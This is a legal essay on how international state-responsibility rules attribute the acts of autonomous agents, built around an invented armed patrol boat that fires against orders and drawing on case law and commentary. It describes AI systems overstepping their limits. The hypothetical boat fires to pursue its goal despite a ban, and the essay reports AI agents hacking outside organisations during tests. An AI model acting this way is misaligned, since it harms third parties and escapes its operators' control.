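# Whose intent an autonomous agent's act expresses: state responsibility and what adversaries can infer

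## How a state acts in law, and what changes when a machine acts for it

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state must answer for breaking its obligations, and what it owes afterwards. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility, contains most of its rules. The Commission is a United Nations body of jurists who codify international law. Their articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only as far as they record custom, meaning practice that states follow because they think the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, repeated in its July 2025 opinion on climate change that the articles reflect custom "in many respects". Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution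 of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, find that courts, governments and scholars agree that Articles 4 to 11, which settle whose conduct counts as a state's, are custom. They cite a UN tally of 163 cases that referred to the articles between 2001 and January 2016.

The drafters had soldiers, police officers and ministers in mind, not autonomous agents, which are software or robotic systems that choose and carry out steps without human approval of each one. When such a system harms a foreign state, lawyers still have to apply the drafters' rules.

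### An invented case

The following case is invented. State A and State B are at peace but on bad terms. An uncrewed patrol boat leaves a port in State A with orders to shadow one of State B's coastguard cutters and not to fire. Some hours later, the boat fires on the cutter on the high seas, damaging it and wounding two of its crew. Nobody in State A approved the shot.

The legal answer depends heavily on who runs the boat, so the case has three versions. In the first, State A's navy runs it, with sailors at the control station. In the second, a contractor runs it for the navy, with its own staff at the controls. In the third, a private firm runs it out of State A's port for its own purposes, and no official has ordered the voyage, paid for it or helped with it. The principal (the person, company or state on whose behalf an agent acts) is State A in the first version and the firm in the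 third. It is less clear who the principal is in the second, and this causes much of the legal difficulty.

Navies are already close to this. Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, reported that the Pentagon had confirmed using uncrewed speedboats for patrols in its campaign against Iran, where one model had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles. There was no sign then that the United States had used such boats to attack anything. By July, three drone boats had hit the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, the first American use of sea drones in combat (Schogol, 2026, *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes*). Those strikes were deliberate, and the US military announced them the next day. The private version is also plausible, at least as far as the voyage goes. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned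 Vessels* (2026) reported a US Coast Guard complaint that operators were running uncrewed vessels in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports without first coordinating with the officers in charge there.

### The two elements of a wrongful act

A state is a legal person that cannot act by itself. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, said in 1923 that states act "only by and through their agents and representatives". The law therefore needs a rule for deciding whose acts count as the state's. Lawyers call applying that rule attribution of conduct.

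Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. In 1980, after militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran, the International Court first considered how far the acts were legally attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

The two elements are independent of each other. When the navy's boat follows the cutter at a safe distance, that is State A's conduct as much as the shot is, but following a ship on the high seas is ordinarily lawful. The boat's disobedience doesn't make the shot wrongful either, because the order not to fire is an internal matter for State A. The International Law Commission was explicit that breaking a state's own law is not, as such, a breach of international law. State B's complaint is about the damaged cutter and the wounded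 crew, and it has no right to have State A's navy obey orders.

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that mines lay in its waters and warned nobody. State A could likewise be responsible even in the case of the private firm's boat, because of what its own officials failed to do.

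Article 2 requires neither damage nor intent. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 opinion that a state can be responsible whether or not its act caused harm, so a shot that missed the cutter could still have been a wrong. The Commission's position was that only the act matters, not the intent behind it, unless the particular obligation includes a mental element, as the ban on genocide does.

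Attribution is harder in some versions of the case than in others. A navy is an organ of the state, meaning that it is part of the state under the state's own law. Together, Articles 4 and 7 attribute an organ's official conduct to the state, whether or not the conduct was ordered. For the contractor's boat, the question is how tightly the navy controlled the operation. For the private firm's boat, the starting point is that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

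International law does not attribute to a state everything done by its nationals and companies, although the Commission observed that in theory it could. The limit is there partly to confine responsibility to what engages the state as an organisation and partly to recognise that people act on their own account. The rule has a long history. After gunmen killed the chairman and several members of an international border commission on Greek soil in 1923, a panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch and try the criminals.

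The Commission wrote in its commentary that an act of the state must involve some action or omission "by a human being ...", and the patrol boat is neither. Chen and colleagues raise the same worry about cyber operations, where systems that run with little or no human intervention can obscure the human agency that responsibility has traditionally required. Zigane is less troubled, arguing in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that artificial intelligence does not change the two conditions of Article 2, and that what armed forces do with its aid is attributable to their state in the ordinary way. The difficulty arises when an armed group outside the state uses the system and a claimant must prove that the state controlled the group, because opaque software and thin chains of command leave little evidence of that control.

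These positions differ less than they seem to. Somebody in State A's navy armed the boat, wrote its orders and launched it, so there was human conduct, but it is harder to identify a person who decided on the shot.

### Rules of conduct and rules of responsibility

Primary rules, not Article 2, determine what State A may do at sea. Lawyers use that term for rules that impose obligations, such as not to use force against another state and not to knowingly let others use your territory to harm it. Secondary rules apply once somebody alleges a breach. They cover whose act it was, whether anything excuses it, and what follows, which may include stopping the wrong, making reparation, and countermeasures (steps, otherwise unlawful, that an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer comply). The Articles on State Responsibility contain only secondary rules, because the Commission deliberately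 kept the two kinds apart.

The climate opinion shows how the primary rule determines which conduct must be attributed to the state. Some participants had argued that the conduct of private actors who cause emissions is not attributable to states. The Court replied that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate with due diligence (to take reasonable steps against harm by others), not the emission itself, so the private actors' conduct need not be attributed to the state. The same reasoning could apply to the private firm's boat.

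States could adopt a new primary rule for autonomous systems, such as a treaty forbidding some armed boats altogether. They could also adopt a new secondary rule making states responsible for everything their machines do, since the Articles leave room for special rules of that kind. Neither exists yet. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported from Geneva on 21 November that a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had ended without launching treaty negotiations, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the same outcome more favourably, but also reported that a majority wanted a binding agreement and that the United States and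 Russia were reluctant. Until states agree on a special rule, the general rules govern the patrol boat. The International Court of Justice has held that those rules do not vary with the type of wrong unless states have clearly agreed otherwise.

### Three things people call attribution

The word causes a lot of confusion because engineers, ministers and judges all use it. Chen and colleagues separate three meanings, which are easy to tell apart using the example of the boat.

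- Technical attribution is the factual finding of which machine, network or group carried out an operation: State B's investigators match shell fragments and radar tracks to one particular hull.
- Political attribution is a public declaration of blame, often resting on intelligence: State B's foreign minister announces that State A has attacked a coastguard vessel.
- Legal attribution is attribution of conduct in the sense of Article 2: a tribunal holds that the shot was an act of State A, because State A's navy ran the boat.

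The technical finding is evidence for the legal one, but neither it nor the minister's announcement establishes responsibility. The announcement alone cannot justify countermeasures either. A claimant has to show who acted and how they were connected to the state, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has required "reasonable certainty" on both.

In cyber operations the first step is notoriously difficult, because attackers hide behind borrowed machines and deniable groups. The patrol boat is much easier to identify, because it probably has a number on its bow and the cutter's crew have been filming it all morning. State B may know within the hour whose boat it was and still have no idea why it fired. None of the three kinds of attribution is a finding about intent, but a minister who says "attacked" instead of "hit" is making a claim about intent.

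### What autonomy is, and why the boat may not do as ordered

There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US military's working definition, in Directive 3000.09, is a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition depends on what the human still does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. Even this definition is not very stable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. For the patrol boat, these fine distinctions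 matter less than the fact that it does not wait for its operators to approve each step, though they may watch it on a screen all day.

That allows for what the Pentagon calls an unintended engagement. One purpose of the current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to reduce the failures that lead to such engagements. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined one as a use of force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The idea extends easily to a cyber agent that breaks into a network its operators never meant it to touch.

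Plain error is the most familiar cause. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, described a test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The same sort of fault could plausibly occur in a system that controls a gun.

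A system can also work exactly as its engineers built it and meet something they did not foresee, which might be as simple as a cutter launching a flare or turning sharply towards the boat. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, points out that commanders can trust such a weapon only in situations covered by its data and test scenarios, and that real combat often falls outside them.

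An adversary may also tamper with the system by hacking its code, jamming its link to the operators, or spoofing its sensors (feeding them false signals). Tampering differs from the other causes because the shot may then express the intent of someone other than State A, such as a third state that would welcome a conflict between the other two.

The last cause is the pursuit of a goal by means nobody wanted. Suppose the boat's software gives much more weight to keeping the cutter in sight than to the ban on firing. When the cutter speeds up, the boat shoots at its propellers, which serves the goal it was given but breaks the ban. Sacks notes that designers often build these systems to decide fast and act on any opening they perceive, and that in wargames this made the systems more likely than people to escalate.

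Even State A may struggle to tell these causes apart afterwards. Sacks wrote in 2023 that the neural networks inside such systems give engineers little insight into why they reach a decision. State A may not know what happened with its own boat, which would make it hard to reassure anyone.

### Deliberate, accidental, inadvertent

Three explanations fit what the cutter's crew saw. The shot may have been deliberate, if someone in State A wanted the cutter hit and the order not to fire was only for show. It may have been an accident, produced by one of the causes above. Or State A may have intended the act but misjudged how State B would take it. For example, an officer may have allowed the boat to fire warning shots close to the bow, whatever the written orders said, and considered this routine, while State B saw an attack. Strategists call a crisis that results from such a misjudgement inadvertent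 escalation. Sacks distinguishes it from accidental escalation, where the triggering event was itself unintended.

One of these labels usually fits the whole incident when a ship is crewed, but different parts of the patrol boat incident may need different labels. State A deliberately sent an armed, autonomous boat to trail a foreign coastguard. The shot may have been an accident, and State A may have failed to see how provocative the shadowing was. All three labels could then apply to the same incident, and State B has no particular reason to start with the part that State A would prefer.

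State B's government now has a damaged cutter in port. It must decide who is responsible for the shot and what, if anything, it may conclude about whether State A intended it.

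## Who can hold the intent behind an automated act

Nobody stood at the patrol boat's gun, so State B has to look for intent among people who made their decisions hours or years before the shot. The five candidates are the developer who set the software's objective, the official who authorised the deployment, the operator who gave the boat its task, the institution whose policy they followed, and the system itself.

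The developer would have intended the shot by building the software to fire in a situation like this one. The evidence would be in the design documents, the weight the code gives to each goal, and the tests the team ran or skipped. An official would have intended the shot by sending the boat out hoping it would fire. An investigator would want the briefing papers and an explanation of why a shadowing mission needed a gun. An operator could have intended the shot by wording the task to provoke it, or by watching the gun turn towards the cutter and deliberately not pressing the stop button. The control station's recordings might show that.

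Intent is harder to attribute to an institution, because a navy has no mind apart from its members. One workable definition is that an institution intends a result if it adopted a policy, through its normal procedures, to bring that result about. State A's navy might have a policy of making patrols dangerous for State B, even if nobody on duty that day wanted this particular shot. Evidence of such a policy would include the navy's rules on opening fire and its treatment of earlier incidents. For example, it would be a hint if the navy had promoted the commander after the last collision.

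The software can "intend" something only in a functional sense, meaning that it predicted firing would slow the cutter and fired because of that prediction. Engineers could test this by replaying the encounter with different inputs. If the boat holds its fire whenever the simulated cutter is already slow, the software probably fired to slow the cutter. The test would not show whether any human wanted the cutter slowed with a gun.

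Each of the five can have a different intent. Suppose an engineer gave pursuit too much weight without noticing the danger. A commodore read that the boat had fired without orders in one of forty trials, and approved the deployment anyway. The operator wanted a quiet shift. The navy's policy was to harass State B's patrols but never to shoot at them. The software aimed at the propellers, so the shot had a purpose in the functional sense, but no human shared that purpose.

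### Intending, risking and overlooking

A person intends an outcome if it is their aim or a step they have chosen towards that aim. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and unreasonably going ahead. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, often because the person did not foresee a risk they should have foreseen. Legal systems define these terms slightly differently, and some count an outcome as intended if the person knew it was practically certain.

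The commodore looks reckless, since the trial report described what later happened. The engineer may have been negligent, depending on what a competent engineer would have checked, and the operator may not be at fault.

When a person delegates a goal to an agent, they intend even less of what it does. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within months, and asks whether the instruction carries implicit limits. The user intends the profit but has not considered most of the ways of making it, and can hardly have chosen fraud without thinking of it. Similarly, whoever told the boat to stay with the cutter intended the pursuit but not the shot.

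This excuse has limits. A principal who sets a goal knowing that it can't be reached without some forbidden step is close to choosing that step. A principal who has seen the system take such steps before is at least knowingly risking that it will do so again.

### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software had acted alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that others could trade. B2C2 traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. The software normally set its prices from other people's orders. In case there were too few orders, Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another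 cryptocurrency, which was then worth about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program, which stopped posting orders. By 19 April the order book was nearly empty. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

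Quoine's main defence was that the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, and in some cases if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 had known the trades were happening, so the trial judge had to decide whose knowledge counted. For a robot or trading software, he thought, it is that of the programmer who caused it to work as it did, whereas for a kitchen blender it is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on.

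Four of the five appeal judges agreed, but they extended the relevant period to run from the programming until the contract is formed, because someone might learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. They also answered the objection that no programmer can foresee a particular future mistake. Under their test, the programmer need only have written the code when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and have meant to exploit that.

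Boonen knew that the order book might empty, but he thought trades at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered in detail how they might happen. He chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority held that the customers' mistake was in any case about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract, and the trades stood.

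The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it artificial to search the programmer's mind for a view of events that had not yet happened. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a gross error. He wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The judges also disagreed about an email that Boonen sent the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought it showed that B2C2 had recognised the mistake at once. The majority thought it came too late to prove what Boonen knew beforehand and, if anything, helped him, since a man who had planned for such a mistake would not have reacted like that.

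Applying the majority's approach to the patrol boat means examining the engineer's files and whatever the operators learned before the gun fired, while applying Mance's means asking how a reasonable officer would react to news of the shot. Mance's test is a good way to decide whether a result should stand, but it does not show whether anyone wanted that result.

The majority also stressed a limit to their approach. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could work back from its actions to Boonen's instructions. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". If the boat's software learned its responses from data, no programmer chose the particular response it gave here.

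### Hacking law when no human chose to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US hacking statute, applies to whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later said that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), some of Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, but because of a configuration error they were not. Anthropic's staff had wanted the models to hack, but only a simulated target.

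Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts foresaw an extremely high burden for prosecutors in such cases, since there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack into other networks. Techdirt found a general consensus that the statute probably did not apply, partly because no human had decided to break in.

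A court convicted Robert Morris under the same statute for a 1988 worm that accidentally disabled parts of the early internet. Morris had released a program built to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that the statute required intent to gain access but not intent to cause damage. The case is therefore a weaker comparison than it looks, though some people raised it as an objection.

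A security executive quoted by Tucker hesitantly compared the companies to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting anyone mauled but knowing it could happen. That describes recklessness, or at least negligence, which a statute requiring intentional access does not cover.

In *Amazon v Perplexity*, a dispute over a browser assistant that shops on its users' behalf, one judge asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia. The federal appeals court did not need to answer that question in its 4 August decision. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position. That reasoning works for shopping because the user asked the assistant to shop,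 but it helps much less when an agent enters a network that nobody asked it to enter.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, according to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*. That claim depends on what the company knew and failed to do, not on whether anyone wanted a break-in.

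### What the UK statement settles

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, mostly left intent out of its statement of 7 July 2026. The statement covers how the private law of England and Wales treats harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements.

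The Taskforce stated that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable, and responsibility must fall on people and companies. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's main conclusion on agents, that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". More autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. Where a claim requires a guilty mind, it must be a human one. For example, a chatbot's false statement amounts to deceit only if the developer or user intended the falsehood or was reckless about it, and also intended someone to believe it.

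The Taskforce left open whether the developer or the deployer is liable in a given case. That depends on what the system could do, how autonomous it was and how closely people supervised it, or should have. Much also depends on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. It is easy to foresee that an armed boat might fire at something, but not that it would shoot at a coastguard cutter's propellers to keep the cutter in view. Blycha and colleagues favour the broad description, arguing that published incidents have made the unpredictability of agents part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it as an excuse.

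### Agency law as a model

The common law of agency governs people who act for others, and it seems a natural fit for software already called agents. It recognises two main kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, if the principal's conduct created that belief.

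The patrol boat had no actual authority to fire, unless the order was only for show and somebody had signalled the opposite. State B might argue that the boat had apparent authority because State A mounted a gun on it and sent it after the cutter. But that doctrine mainly protects people who rely on appearances when they deal with an agent, such as a supplier who signs a contract with a company's purchasing manager. The cutter's crew did not rely on the boat's apparent authority. The doctrine also binds principals to acts they never wanted, so a finding of apparent authority would not be evidence of intent.

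A deeper objection to applying agency law is that software cannot consent, owe loyalty or pay damages. The leading American restatement, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one of loyalty, to which the agent must consent. A human agent who exceeds his authority can be sued or dismissed. It is also unclear what it would mean for a program to believe something "reasonably". Kolt still finds agency law useful for describing the problems, but he doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

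According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A Munich court reached a similar result in June 2026 without treating the AI as an agent. It held Google liable for false AI-written search summaries because they were "the defendant's own statements". On that reasoning, the AI needs no legal duties because the law does not treat it as a separate actor.

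### Why states are different

None of this transfers directly to states. Domestic courts divide blame among separate persons, so it matters whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. In the navy's version of the patrol boat case, the commodore and the operator both act as State A, and a tribunal can hold State A responsible without choosing between them. International law also has no general standard of fault like the one in the English law of negligence.

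International judges may borrow principles that national legal systems share, but so far there is little to borrow on autonomous agents. The Singapore judges split, the American statute may change, and the British statement is not binding.

Boonen gave evidence at the trial, and the judge could decide whether to believe him. But State B cannot summon State A's engineers, and the International Court of Justice cannot hear the case unless State A has consented to its jurisdiction.

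## When a state's own system exceeds its orders

If State A's navy runs the patrol boat, Articles 4 and 7 let State B attribute the shot to State A without proving what anyone intended. Article 4 covers the conduct of a state's organs, and Article 7 includes ultra vires conduct, in which an organ exceeds its authority or breaks its instructions. Tribunals settled both rules long ago for soldiers and police officers, but lawyers still disagree about how they apply to machines.

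### The navy, its sailors and its boat

Under Article 4, an organ can belong to any branch of government, central or local, and can be of any rank. The commodore who approved the deployment and the operator on watch are therefore organs, just as the navy is.

The boat fired when neither of them did. It may be an instrument, like a rifle or a sea mine, in which case the navy acts by using it. Or it may be more like a sailor, whose own conduct the law attributes to the state. State A is ordinarily responsible for the shot either way. The distinction matters in unusual cases, such as when the boat pursues a purpose unrelated to its mission or someone has hijacked it.

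### Looking for a human act

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the wording of the Articles and their commentary, which refer throughout to persons, individuals and human beings. She concludes that without human conduct there is nothing to attribute. She also argues that the human conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. An operator who nominally supervises a system too fast to follow has arguably done nothing when it fires, so she looks for the people whose choices did shape the outcome. She finds them in different places in four scenarios:

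1. An operator has real control. For example, a soldier uses object-recognition software as an aid but can also see the target directly. The operator's conduct is the basis for attribution.
2. A system runs by itself once somebody switches it on, as some air-defence systems do when they fire at incoming threats. The operator may be able to abort an attack, but has little time and little idea of what is happening. The relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.
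3. A system recommends and a human decides, as with software that suggests targets. If the operator can really weigh the suggestions, the operator's conduct counts. If speed and volume have turned approval into a formality, the stronger basis is the decision to adopt the system.
4. A future system is so independent, perhaps even sentient, that its behaviour has only a vague connection with any human decision. The law could then treat the machine itself as acting under the state's direction or control, and attribute its conduct under Article 8, a rule made for outsiders whom a state directs.

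Boutin is uncomfortable with the last of these solutions, because it implies that a machine can be an independent agent with some sort of subjectivity, and she would rather preserve the role of humans. But she finds no "responsibility gap" for states in any of the four, though lawyers have to look less at operators and more at commanders, officials and developers.

Like the air-defence system, the patrol boat has an operator who can watch it, but it doesn't wait for approval. On Boutin's account, the conduct that counts is the commodore's approval of the deployment and the choices of whichever officers set the boat's limits. The choice of the engineer who gave pursuit too much weight also counts if the engineer worked for the navy. Counting the choice of an engineer at an outside company would require a separate rule.

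### Whether unpredictability breaks the link

The main objection is that the people who made these decisions did not, in any ordinary sense, decide on the shot. The philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out in 2004 that machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings are bound to make mistakes, and that neither their makers nor their users can foresee them all. Suppose that, unlike in the earlier version of the story, the boat had never fired without orders in testing, and that it then fired on a patrol the commodore had authorised it to carry out. Someone could say that the shot happened to the navy and was not the navy's own act.

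In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) replies that the decision to deploy is all the human conduct the law requires. She relies on Roberto Ago, whose reports to the International Law Commission were the basis of its attribution rules. Ago held that attribution has nothing to do with natural causation, because a state cannot act by itself and an act becomes the state's only when a legal rule makes it so. The Commission accepted this, and its commentary distinguishes attribution from factual causality. On Gaeta's reading, the act is attributable to the state if the people who deployed the system were performing a state function, even if the software then produced the breach by itself.

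Gaeta also finds an inconsistency in the causal approach. Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a sufficient link for an air-defence system in automatic mode. Somebody must also decide to deploy a far more independent machine before it can act, and it is hard to see why that decision should suffice in one case but not the other. If causation is that broad, Gaeta argues, the requirement adds nothing wherever a person has acted.

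I think she is right about the law, though the two disagree less than her criticism suggests.

Gaeta applies the scenario of the highly independent machine to any weapon that runs without an operator being able to intervene, whereas Boutin had in mind machines that nobody has built. Both would attribute the patrol boat's conduct to State A.

Gaeta's practical worry is that if a state could disown an attack because its software was unpredictable, it would have a ready excuse. States already disclose little about their military operations, so outsiders could rarely disprove the excuse.

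Her argument applies less clearly to peacetime, because her main example is a military attack that hits the wrong target. In that example somebody launched an attack, but the commodore only sent a boat to watch a cutter. It therefore matters whether State A's act is sending the boat or firing the shot. If it is only sending the boat, State B must show that deploying such a boat was unlawful, and following a ship on the high seas ordinarily isn't. If it is firing the shot, State B need only show that shooting at the cutter was unlawful.

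The Articles suggest that the state's act is the shot itself. Article 23 excuses "an act of a State" when force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event, makes it materially impossible for the state to comply. One of the Commission's examples is a state aircraft that enters foreign airspace because of damage or loss of control. Nobody chose that intrusion, but if it were not the state's act, there would be nothing to excuse. By the same logic, a shot from the navy's gun on the navy's patrol is State A's act, even if nobody chose it.

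### A weapon as something like an organ

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that under existing law a commander's decision links the system's act to the state. In her example, an automated gun guards State Alpha's military base near a front line. Villagers who are fleeing an armed group approach the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the warnings. The gun classifies them as a threat and fires without anyone confirming the target. State Alpha is responsible because the commander is an organ of the state and was wrong to employ such a weapon.

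Her proposal concerns another category, "fully autonomous" weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework. She wrote in 2022 that no such weapon existed and that many military experts considered the idea pure fantasy. If a state ever fielded one, she suggests, the law could treat it as a state agent, similar to an organ, and attribute its conduct directly to the state.

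Her reason is fairness to the commander. A complicated weapon might pass its legal review, be used in a situation just like those in its tests, and still malfunction. If the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, a careful commander could face disciplinary or even criminal charges.

Pacholska looks for a legal basis in the Commission's commentary, which often refers to "organs or agents" without defining an agent. In 1949 the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". She sees nothing in that definition that rules out objects, although the word "person" is an obvious difficulty. She acknowledges that she is arguing for what the law should be, and says that treating the weapon as an agent would give it neither legal personality nor moral standing. International law has no general rule that makes states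 responsible for their objects, only special regimes such as the one for space objects.

The unfairness is real, but there may be a simpler way to avoid it. Pacholska herself notes that a claimant can establish state responsibility without proving that anyone was culpable. A tribunal can therefore hold State A responsible for the shot even if State A's military courts find that the commodore did nothing wrong.

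In *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rohit Gupta argues that a machine cannot be a state organ. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee had suggested that an AI system might qualify, since Article 4 lets states determine their organs through their own law. Gupta answers that the terms "organ", "entity" and "group" in the Articles refer to the humans behind the conduct, so a state cannot make software an organ by passing a statute. He thinks Article 7 also applies only when a human exceeds their authority, so it can cover the commander who approved the system but not the system itself. He objects that Pacholska and others show that nothing forbids their reading but find no positive basis for it.

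Gupta is also wrong to say that Boutin absolves the state in her scenario of the highly independent machine, since she suggests Article 8 as a way to hold it responsible. Gupta himself considers the existing rules sufficient to hold states responsible for today's systems. For a truly independent system, he would rely on the state's duty to prevent harm to others, though he admits that a state might then argue that it had done its best.

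### Why Article 4 and not Article 8

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly about parliamentary oversight of cyber weapons, argues that lawyers invoke Article 8 too readily. When a military cyber command deploys an autonomous system, attribution under Article 4 does not depend on who or what carried out the operation. Article 8 would require State B to prove that State A had effective control of the particular operation, a demanding test that State B has no reason to take on when the system belongs to State A's own forces.

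The possibility that a machine will exceed its orders is another reason to prefer Article 4. As Gaeta points out against Boutin, Article 7 does not apply to conduct attributed under Article 8. The commentary reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) also excludes from Article 8 incidental conduct that "escaped from the State's direction or control". If State A's boat were an Article 8 agent, State A could argue that its responsibility ended when the boat stopped following orders. That argument fails under Article 4 because the navy remains a state organ even when the boat exceeds its orders.

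The instrument view therefore describes current law better. The navy is the organ, the boat is its equipment, and the human conduct is that of the people who sent the boat out.

### How Article 7 works

Article 7 covers a state's own organs, organs that another state has placed at its disposal, and bodies outside the state that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private prison company. It does not cover outsiders who merely act under the state's direction.

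The rule's one condition is that the organ or person must be acting in an official capacity. The Commission distinguished official conduct, however unlawful, from conduct so far removed from a person's functions that it is private. It summarized the test as whether the person acted with apparent authority. The victim need not have relied on the appearance of authority, as the law of agency would require, so the cutter's crew can invoke it.

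In 1907, Juan Franco, a deputy constable in Texas, assaulted the Mexican consul in El Paso on the street, apparently out of personal hostility. Some weeks later he attacked him again on a streetcar, but this time he showed his badge and took the consul to jail. A claims commission held the United States responsible only for the second attack.

Using the state's property does not by itself make an act the state's. In *Yeager v Iran* (1987), an employee of Iran Air, a state-controlled airline, demanded extra money to let the claimant's daughter board a flight for which she had a confirmed ticket. According to the United Nations volume, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found that the employee had acted privately. The Tribunal stated that purely private acts are not the state's even when an organ commits them with means the state provided.

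The distinction matters less when the conduct recurs. The Commission reasoned that in such cases the state knew, or ought to have known, about it and should have stepped in. If State A's boats fired on foreign vessels every few months, State A would struggle to present each shot as an isolated incident.

In 1898, when Italy asked for its opinion on a dispute with Peru, Spain gave a practical reason for holding states responsible even for acts they had forbidden. Spain warned that without such a rule, states could commit abuses freely, because victims could hardly ever prove whether an official had acted on orders. State B would have the same difficulty proving whether the order not to fire was sincere or only for show.

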